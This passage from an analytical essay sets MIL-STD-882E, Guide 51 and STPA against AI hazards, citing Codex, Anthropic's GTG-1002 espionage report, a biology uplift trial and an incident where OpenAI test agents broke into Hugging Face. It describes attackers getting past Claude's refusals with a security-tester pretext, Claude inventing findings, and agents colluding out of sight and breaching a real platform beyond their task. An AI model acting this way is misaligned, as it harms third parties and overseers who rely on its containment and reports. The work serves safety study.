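The directive requires system safety under MIL-STD-882E for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that use AI. It also requires developers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and verify that any AI is robust. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless they belong to a few exempt groups, such as supervised systems that defend bases against missile salvos. At the first review, the officials check that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

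In 2024, DeLuca and Vega referred engineers to the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* for software safety in general. The 2012 standard already listed a handbook of that name in its references, when few weapons could have contained a modern learned recogniser.

A department instruction on AI that writes software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. That review would catch some errors in the code around a recogniser, but the instruction does not address how often a trained model may misidentify a target.

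A memorandum of 28 September speeds up approvals for weapons that counter drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Retraining the recogniser could count as such a change. Heavier civilian traffic raised the number of wrong engagements fourteenfold in the valley example, but it is less clear whether that would count as a material change.

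In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published answers from officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding. The office that helps teach them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

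The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

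## OpenAI's hazard analysis of a code-writing model

Because a target recogniser has one job, its owner can usually say which of its results are wrong. A model that writes software on request does whatever task the user sets, so its code can be exactly what the user wanted and still do great harm to somebody else. OpenAI faced this problem with Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Codex wrote code from a user's description or completed a program the user had started.

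*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) summarised a hazard analysis of Codex, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) gave a fuller account. Khlaaf and colleagues analysed the interface (API) through which customers sent requests to Codex, rather than the model alone. Some of their examples involve Copilot, the GitHub assistant that offered Codex's suggestions while a programmer typed.

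A hazard analysis normally starts from what engineers already know about what a system can do and how it can fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested the model first. It handled two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more. It failed at programs that coordinate several processes at once, and it could not design software made of many parts. Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the request. Khlaaf and colleagues based their probability estimates on these results, which describe a model from 2021.

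### What the analysts took from MIL-STD-882E

Khlaaf and colleagues cited the 2012 edition of the standard for their probability levels, A to E. They kept four severity categories but rewrote their definitions, because they thought the standard's could not cover the new harms from language models.

| Severity | Close to the 2012 standard | Added for language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact | "Direct harm", loss of a system |
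| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, several people in hospital, reversible significant environmental impact | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation, discrimination, "consequential error" affecting many people |
| 3 Major | Injury, reversible moderate environmental impact | Consequential error affecting a few people |
| 4 Minor | Injury without long-term harm, minimal environmental impact | Consequential error without long-term harm |

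The table drops MIL-STD-882E's dollar thresholds. A separate list defines four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement, discriminatory harm and consequential error (a mistake in judgement that makes somebody's life worse). Direct harm includes emotional injury, such as suffering caused by abusive text. Since the table puts direct harm in category 1, an analyst who applied it literally would have to score a cruel message as Catastrophic, the same as a death. The drafters can't have wanted that, and it shows how hard it is to add psychological and social harms to a scale that grades bodily injury.

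The analysis combines severity and probability into a Hazard Risk Index. MIL-STD-882E (2012) replaced that term with "risk assessment code", so the index and its decision table probably come from an older edition. The table is stricter than the 882E matrix for three codes.

| Codes | Decision for Codex | Level in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix immediately | High |
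| 3A | Unacceptable | Serious |
| 1D, 2C, 3B | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | Serious |
| 2D, 3C | Undesirable | Medium |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable with management review | Medium |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review | Low |

The top rows also differ in whether anyone can accept the risk. A military official can sign for a High risk and field the weapon, but the Codex table provides no way to approve running a service at 2B.

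### Wrong code and correct code

Khlaaf and colleagues sorted the hazards by source, such as application, alignment, system design and law. The hazards fall into different groups when sorted by whether the code did what the user asked.

| Harm from wrong code | Harm from correct code put to bad use |
|---|---|
| Codex suggests code with a security hole. | A malicious layman uses Codex to build aerospace, nuclear or defence technology. |
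| A programmer's own code contains a bug, and Codex adds more. | A propagandist uses it to cut the cost of disinformation or deepfakes. |
| The code looks right but doesn't do the task. | A user builds surveillance or facial recognition tools with less effort. |
| A programmer trusts the output too much and misses a safety detail. | A user gets round the coding purpose and generates harmful text. |

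Biased code is hard to classify as a mishap or an intended effect. If a programmer asks for a program that sorts people by gender and Codex assumes there are only two, the program may run without error and match the request. The programmer and the people it misclassifies may disagree about whether it is wrong.

Khlaaf and colleagues listed a few harms that fit neither column: the loss of programming jobs, greater inequality and the models' energy use. These harms can occur without faulty code or misuse. They come from the system's normal operation, like the cadmium that routine washing released from an engine with no faults.

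In this analysis, "alignment" means how closely the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions, and the alignment entries all concern wrong code. The misuse entries appear under application, because a model that writes a working computer virus on request is perfectly aligned by this definition.

### What happened to "unplanned"

The analysts replaced the condition that the event be unplanned with a causal link. A loss occurs when information from the API "causes or contributes to risk of" injury, damage or one of the other direct harms. For incitement, the information must be a significant cause of a person's decision to hurt themselves or others. The loss counts even if that person acts entirely on purpose.

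OpenAI may not have needed to drop the military definition of a mishap. The owner's standpoint fits MIL-STD-882E best, and from that standpoint OpenAI neither plans nor wants an attack by a customer, just as an army doesn't plan for an intruder to set off its shells. An analyst could therefore have kept the military definition and still logged the attack as a mishap, though the causal wording makes this argument unnecessary.

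The framework also counts deaths that a weapons programme would not. Its weapons entry includes the deaths of "both civilians and military personnel". Suppose a government uses Codex to write part of a missile's software, and the missile kills three enemy soldiers. The missile programme does not score those deaths because it intended them. The analyst of the code-writing model has to count them under the wording of direct harm, even if the strike was lawful. The framework has no exemption for lawful force, and whether a supplier of general-purpose software needs one depends on how much military work it takes on.

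### A bug and a weapon, scored

Khlaaf and colleagues gave the bug hazard the code 2B. In their example, a programmer improving software with Copilot enters a line containing a mistake, Copilot adds further defects, and the finished product compromises its users' privacy and security. The severity rating presumably rests on "consequential error" affecting many people, since data leaks seldom cause serious injury. As controls, they proposed security tools that scan the code, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these controls, the hazard's code became 2C, so upper management could accept the risk.

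That step from B to C is a judgement. The analysts conceded that it was "still an open question" how far each control lowers the index. Formal verification, one of the stronger tools on their list, proves mathematically that a program has a given property, but it would not have worked for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Ruby, the languages Codex mostly wrote in.

The unit of exposure matters here too. In an invented example, one suggestion in 100,000 adds an exploitable hole, a programmer accepts 10,000 suggestions a year, and a scanner catches nine holes in ten. The letters are probability levels, assigned using the example values in MIL-STD-882E.

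| Unit | Without the scanner | With the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 2D (Undesirable) | 2D (Undesirable) |
| One programmer for a year | 2B (Unacceptable) | 2C (Undesirable) |
| 1,000 programmers for a year | 2A (Unacceptable) | 2A (Unacceptable) |

A company that serves 1,000 programmers would still expect ten holes a year with the scanner, compared with 100 without it. Only the middle row matches the published change from 2B to 2C.

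OpenAI rated the weapons hazard 1E, meaning a severity of Catastrophic and a probability of Improbable. In this scenario, a user gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, the model successfully writes some of its code, and people die. OpenAI rated the probability Improbable only because Codex could not yet write code for anything beyond small, tightly specified tasks.

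The two controls limited the number of requests and the helper functions the model could generate. Khlaaf and colleagues recorded the result as 3E. This looks like a mistake, because slowing down a weapon builder doesn't make the weapon less deadly. The controls affect probability, which already had the lowest letter, so an analyst who wanted to show progress could only change the severity. Forbes's example of the cadmium-plated blades has the same flaw. The change from 1E to 3E didn't affect the decision, since both are acceptable with management review.

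As the model improves, the first hazard should shrink because better code has fewer bugs. The second should grow because its low rating depended on the model being bad at the work. If a later version could produce the same software often enough to reach level C, the risk assessment code would be 1C, and the table would require OpenAI to stop operations even though the product had improved for customers.

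The controls also make the product less useful. A bug scanner helps nearly everyone who writes software. Limiting helper functions makes the model worse for honest programmers and weapon builders alike, and the analysts accepted that strict rate limits would hold back harmless applications. OpenAI wanted fewer dangerous programs and more useful ones, but it often couldn't tell from the request alone which kind a program would be.

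### Khlaaf's case against "alignment" as safety

After leaving OpenAI, Khlaaf returned to the subject at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends MIL-STD-882E as a base for assessing AI. Khlaaf prefers it to hardware methods, which measure how often parts fail at random. Software faults are systematic and recur whenever the same conditions do, so counting breakdowns won't find them. She also prefers it to security scoring, which rates threats to a system, whereas the concern here is what the system does to others.

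Her main complaint is that AI developers use "safety" to mean alignment with human values or intentions. She argues that a statement of what somebody wants from a system is a requirement, while engineers use "safety" to mean the absence of harm to others, including harm that arises from "the intent itself". A developer who confuses meeting a requirement with being safe can declare a system safe because it does what he intended. She also objects that AI papers use "risk" interchangeably with "hazard" and "threat".

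This argument is hard to reconcile with the standard Khlaaf recommends, because MIL-STD-882E excludes harm that the system's owner intended. Her own definition of a hazard, a condition that can result in a system producing harm or undesirable effects, includes such harm. She uses the standard's scales and matrix without the clause that limits which harms they apply to. That is a sensible choice for a company that sells software to the public, but anyone who follows her advice and copies the standard's definitions will get a narrower analysis than hers.

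An alignment researcher could answer that Khlaaf criticizes too narrow a version of alignment. The definition she quotes refers to human values, and most people value not hurting bystanders, so a model aligned in that sense would refuse to write the virus. Koopman and Widen also define safety partly as meeting a set of constraints, so a requirement can be a safety measure if it protects the right people. Khlaaf replies that even a well-meant specification can cause unexpected damage, so someone still has to look for hazards. I think she is right about that, but it doesn't follow that alignment has no place within safety.

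Her remedy is an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She finds the 2022 framework, of which she was the lead author, too general to guide an analyst, and proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Each assessment covers the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and assets. Her worked example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. It may miss a cancer on darker skin, a risk she scores 2B.

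A general-purpose model sells because its maker did not have to choose its uses in advance, so assessing each use could go on forever. Khlaaf responds that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. That is a fair answer for a hospital that wants to buy a classifier, but it helps less with misuse, because an attacker has no reason to stay inside the declared domain. Misuse is also harder to detect. A car's sensors can detect conditions outside its domain, such as snow, but a request for a program that scans a network can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or the network's own engineer.

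### Foreseeable misuse in Guide 51

Drafters of product standards have long had definitions of harm and hazard that omit the word "unplanned". *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), known as Guide 51, covers how committees at the two main international standards bodies should write about safety. Under its definitions, harm means hurting people or their health, or damaging property or the environment, and a hazard is any potential source of harm. These definitions apply whether or not the harm is planned or intended. A live warhead is therefore a hazard, and the only reason the guide does not rule it out is that it defines safety as freedom from risk that society does not tolerate.

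The guide also requires assessing "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. The term is broader than "misuse" in AI policy, which generally implies a harmful purpose.

The guide's wording on reasonably foreseeable misuse could cover a crime, since it has no exception for malice, although its examples of users (the elderly, children and people with disabilities) suggest that the drafters had clumsiness or confusion in mind. The glossary entry for the term in another standard, published by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), adds that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Under that definition, whether a crime counts depends only on whether the behaviour was predictable. For Codex it was, since Khlaaf and colleagues themselves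 proposed a filter for users who ask for an SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

Applying the guide to Codex would add hazards that begin with what a user does. A clinic's receptionist who can't read code might paste a suggestion into the spreadsheet that calculates doses, or a teenager might ask for a program to break into his school's network. Each hazard would need a risk estimate and, if the risk was not tolerable, a change to the product. The 2022 list mentions novices, but mostly for the damage to their productivity and learning. Applying the guide would also remove entries for discrimination, false beliefs and lost jobs, which are harms under its definition only if they damage somebody's health or property.

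### Losses in STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe one in which every component worked. A Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software instead fired a live missile that was better placed.

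An STPA analyst first asks the stakeholders which losses they can't accept. A loss can involve anything they value, including a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops, finds the control actions that could produce a hazard, and works out why someone or something might take them. Leveson and Thomas advise against describing a hazard with words such as "unintended" and "accidental", which are too vague to specify the condition. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) adds that the method does not distinguish intentional from unintentional causes.

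For Codex, that would put both columns of hazards under one heading, such as "the service delivers code that compromises a computer without its owner's consent". A bug and a malicious user's request would be two ways of reaching the same state. The method would also add entries about OpenAI's own decisions, which the 2022 list hardly covers. For example, the company might raise a customer's usage limit before anyone has checked what the customer is building, or release a stronger version while the 1E rating for weapons is still based on tests of the old one.

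However, STPA can also exclude intended harm. Leveson and Thomas say that a state the system needs to achieve its goals is not a hazard, and give an aircraft in flight as the example. If the stakeholders are the army that owns a missile, the explosion on the target is such a state, and the enemy's death isn't a loss unless a stakeholder names it as one. MIL-STD-882E excludes intended harm with the word "unintentional", while STPA can exclude it through the choice of stakeholders. Leveson has also used a similar qualifier. Rising and Leveson (2018) defined safety as freedom from "undesired and unplanned loss events".

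The four approaches give different answers on the same events. For the first column, the table takes the standpoint of the system's owner.

| Event | MIL-STD-882E mishap | Codex loss | Guide 51 harm | STPA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in suggested code gives a patient the wrong dose. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer's virus shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
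| A missile with model-written software kills the soldiers at whom its crew fired. | No | Yes | Yes | Only if a stakeholder lists it |
| A programmer loses her job because the model works well. | No | Yes, on the analysts' list | No | Only if a stakeholder lists it |

Evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes largely from its developers. The handbook claims that STPA found every scenario that traditional analyses did, and many more. Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious about one major rival, HAZOP, which looks for deviations from normal operation. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses.

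### STPA applied to frontier models

By 2025 the leading AI companies had all published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards that apply beyond them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that none of them described in detail a structured way to identify and analyse hazards. The reasoning behind a threshold resembles that behind the 1E estimate for weapons, where the risk was low as long as the model couldn't do the work. But the frameworks Mylius describes include no detailed public equivalent of the log of hazards, triggers and controls that accompanied that estimate in 2022.

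Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario from research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is working against its operators. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and found causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. He suggests using the method to check the coverage of thresholds, model tests and emergency procedures. Because he started from a sketch of a safety argument rather than a deployed product, the study supports the method's usefulness but doesn't show that any company's safeguards are inadequate.

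The scenario also makes it harder to say whose plan counts. With Codex, it could be the company's or its customer's. In control research, the harmful plan may be the model's own, in the sense that its outputs work systematically towards a result that neither the company nor the customer wants. An analyst using MIL-STD-882E would have to decide whether such an event is "unplanned", while one using STPA can list the loss and look for the missing control without settling that question.

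## AI models that give attackers the help they ask for

In 2022 OpenAI could rate the weapons hazard from Codex as Improbable because the model was too weak to write anything large. Anthropic found that by September 2025 customers were using its much stronger model, Claude, to do most of the work in a campaign of computer break-ins to spy on companies and government agencies. Claude made some mistakes, but the harm to the victims came from the tasks it did correctly.

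### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

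The group used Claude Code, which lets the model run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

How much of the work is done by the model and how much by people depends on what one counts. In one sample operation that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work, but they made nearly all the decisions about whom to attack, whether to break in and what to take.

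Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers doubted the account. They questioned whether attackers could have got so much more independent work out of the model than ordinary users did, pointed out that automated hacking tools were nothing new, and complained that Anthropic had released no technical evidence for others to check. The last complaint is fair, because Anthropic names no victims, does not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent, and leaves out the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack. Anthropic also urges security teams to adopt AI for defence, and it sells AI. Even if the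 true share were only half as large, though, the group would have received a great deal of useful help.

There were other cases like GTG-1002. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labels of this kind under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

### Whether Claude malfunctioned

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and no single request revealed their purpose.

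Whether a model malfunctioned when it helped an attacker depends on its specification, if a malfunction is a departure from specified behaviour. If the specification allows help with authorised security tests, the model did what it should have done given the information it had. The case of the autonomous weapon that destroyed a captured tank is similar, and under the Pentagon's directive both would be failures without a malfunction.

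From Anthropic's standpoint, Claude failed by helping the group at all, whereas the group's problem was the results that Claude invented. Anthropic has good reason to stop Claude from inventing results, because this harms honest customers too, but each improvement makes the model more useful to the next attacker.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to estimate the danger that AI models will help someone make a biological weapon, since they cannot wait for a case to study. They usually measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than without one.

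*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory from June to August 2025 to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants instructions for the experiments.

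The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7 per cent | 62.5 per cent |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

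Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks gave an average uplift of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the team chose that analysis after the trial, when it saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Only nine participants succeeded, so the result of 5.2 against 6.6 per cent does not prove that models do not help.

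The trial also shows why strong test scores may not turn into practical help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with your hands. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image to one. Yet those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

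The trial may understate the current danger, because the models date from mid-2025 and a determined attacker might learn to use them better than volunteers with four hours of training. But the task was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the steps separately. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

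### Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5

The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic published its test results for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, in a system card, the document a developer issues on a new model's abilities and risks. The company sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. A later Anthropic card, for Mythos 5.1, explains them in plain terms:

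- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.
- **CB-2:** the model could in effect replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

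According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The CB-1 classification therefore looks like a precaution rather than a finding that novices had succeeded.

The trial tested novices, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's concern about well-resourced groups. A group with trained staff could recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that such expertise may explain why trained researchers have gained more from AI than the trial's participants did. If so, low scores among novices are little reassurance about groups with trained staff.

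### One attack from three standpoints

Neither case is a clear test of MIL-STD-882E. The trial harmed nobody, and espionage may not count as harm under the standard, because a company still has its files after a spy copies them. The Department of Defense's list of costs that make up monetary loss includes repairs, injuries, clean-up and fines, but not the value of secrets.

Suppose an attacker asks a model for help damaging a chemical plant's control system. The model's answers are correct, and the attack bursts a tank and kills two workers, as the attacker wanted. Whether this is a mishap depends on whose plan and intention the analyst uses.

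| Standpoint | Event planned? | Harm intended? | Hazard? | Mishap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Victims | No | No | Yes | Yes |

From the attacker's standpoint, the burst tank is an intended effect, like a missile hitting its target, so the deaths get no score. If he had only wanted to stop production and demand a ransom, the same burst would have been a mishap because the deaths would have been unintentional. A developer who adopted his standpoint would have to analyse only the crimes that did not go as the attacker planned.

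In this case, both the developer and the victims regard the deaths as unintentional. If the developer instead supplied the model to its own government for an attack on an enemy plant, the developer would share the government's plan and would no longer record the deaths in its hazard log, but the victims would still regard them as unintentional.

The developer's standpoint gives the most useful answer for a commercial model, although it leaves open whether harm the developer expects can be unintentional. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic asks why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale, and answers that the same abilities are crucial for defence. A company that reasons this way expects some of its customers to attack somebody. If "unintentional" means "not aimed at", the deaths are still a mishap, because the company's plans would succeed just as well without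 them.

An engineer could then fill in the log as usual. The hazard is a publicly available model that can give this help, and the malicious customer is the "causal factor", the standard's term for whatever triggers a hazard. The order of precedence for mitigation also applies. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is a design choice, a filter that blocks an answer is an engineered feature, and terms of use that forbid attacks are equivalent to a warning sign. Under the standard, training, warnings and doctrine cannot move a hazard to the level "Eliminated", so a developer could not close the entry by tightening its terms of use.

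The 2023 definition of civilian harm would not cover these deaths, because a criminal's attack in peacetime is not a military operation.

### A soldier who misuses a rifle

The armed forces have long dealt with people who misuse working equipment. If a soldier shoots a comrade over a grudge, the rifle has worked as its designers intended, and mishap reporting rules exclude the death.

Criminal investigators take over such cases, and two military rules also send them doubtful cases first. The Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) gives a criminal investigation precedence over a safety investigation until investigators have ruled out crime as a possible cause. A separate Department of Defense instruction covers criminal investigations of deaths outside combat, except those that are clearly accidents.

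Separating safety investigations from legal ones protects both. The Air Force uses safety investigations to prevent future mishaps and legal investigations for everything else. The Department of Defense instruction on mishaps has provisions to keep privileged safety information out of court. This protection makes it easier for a mechanic to admit that he forgot a bolt, but it would be inappropriate for a murderer.

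An AI developer can't hand over its cases as easily as the army can. The army has its own police and courts, and it can usually detain the suspect. Anthropic could ban the accounts of the people behind GTG-1002 but couldn't arrest them, and it says they worked for a foreign state, which is unlikely to prosecute them.

A hosted model also differs from a rifle as a product. A rifle designer learns little from one murder about how to build the next rifle. But a hosted model serves many customers at once, so a deception that works for one attacker may work for others until the developer fixes the model. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its filters for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A safety investigation would recommend product changes like these, even though the cause was a deliberate act.

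### Thresholds in place of a definition of mishap

AI developers mostly leave the question of intention until later. They first specify a dangerous ability, test new models for it, and decide which safeguards a model needs if it has that ability. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes the CB-1 and CB-2 levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and during development of a Critical one.

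A threshold, like a hazard in MIL-STD-882E, describes a condition that exists before anything happens, but a threshold does not refer to an unplanned event. A model that can explain how to make a known weapon is at CB-1 whether a terrorist or a vaccine researcher is asking.

A threshold also does not need a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1 in 2,000 without AI models, and that models multiply it by 1.4. The chance rises from 0.0005 to 0.0007, but both values fall in level D, so the risk assessment code stays 1D. The matrix grades the total risk and does not separate out the part that the developer added, which is what uplift measures.

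Intention also matters when the developer decides who may use the model. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, and offers the public a related model, Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards. Such safeguards also affect harmless users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions to the first public version of Fable went to an older model instead.

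Thresholds are also hard to apply. "Replacing rare expert talent" has no numerical cutoff, and Anthropic's own uncertainty about CB-2 suggests that two careful reviewers could disagree. A trial is the most direct test of uplift, but the one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and could not distinguish a large benefit from none. Its results appeared six months after it ended, when newer models were on sale. Developers deciding before a release therefore rely heavily on written tests, which Hong and colleagues think may overstate how much models help novices in practice.

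A capability threshold can also miss harm that needs no exceptional ability. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools, and its advantage came from having a model coordinate them quickly against many targets. A developer that checked only whether a model could invent new methods of attack might have found little to worry about. Monitoring how customers use the model catches some of the misuse that such a check would miss.

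### Whether to call this safety or security

Anthropic describes its defences against misuse as "safety and security measures". The choice between the two terms matters because safety and security use different methods, and different people do the work in each field.

One argument for calling misuse a safety problem is that its victims can be outside the system. Security teams traditionally protect a system from attackers, but GTG-1002 targeted other organisations, not Anthropic's own computers. Khlaaf drew the same distinction when she recommended MIL-STD-882E over methods that score threats to a system. Guide 51 already asks suppliers to assess foreseeable misuse, and weapons programmes already design shells to withstand an enemy's bullets. A safety process also requires a named official to accept the risk before release, which a team that hunts for attackers after release can't do. A security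 approach is also of little help when an AI agent breaks into a system without any attacker behind it.

The case for treating this as a security problem is that attackers learn. A fuze that fails once in 100 drops will keep failing at about that rate, regardless of who uses it. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, an attacker who tries 300 independent variations has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and can then reuse the one that worked. The 1 per cent failure rate found in testing depends on the requests as well as the filter, so a probability level based on it would mislead the official who accepted the risk.

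The response to GTG-1002 was also security work. Anthropic's investigators attributed the attack, banned accounts and contacted the authorities. A developer may have to keep the findings of such an investigation secret to avoid instructing future attackers. Safety engineers usually want findings published, because other manufacturers can prevent a similar accident only if they know how the first one happened. Calling misuse an accident could also shift blame from the criminal to the company whose product he used.

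Each side is right about a different question. Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, is a safety decision because it exposes third parties to a danger that somebody should formally accept. How likely the safeguards are to hold is a security question, which people should answer by trying to defeat them, not by measuring how often they fail with ordinary users.

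## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could hack. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. An agent is a copy of a model that can run programs and work for hours or days without supervision.

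### What OpenAI had planned

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives a program with a named security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it runs such tests to measure a model's full ability before choosing safeguards. It therefore switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and relied on a sealed environment to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package store.

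Each agent was supposed to work alone against its own test program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents contacted each other through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The three investigators worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a research firm.

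Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They copied credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and put some private data into public repositories. OpenAI did not know at the time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

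### What the agents were looking for

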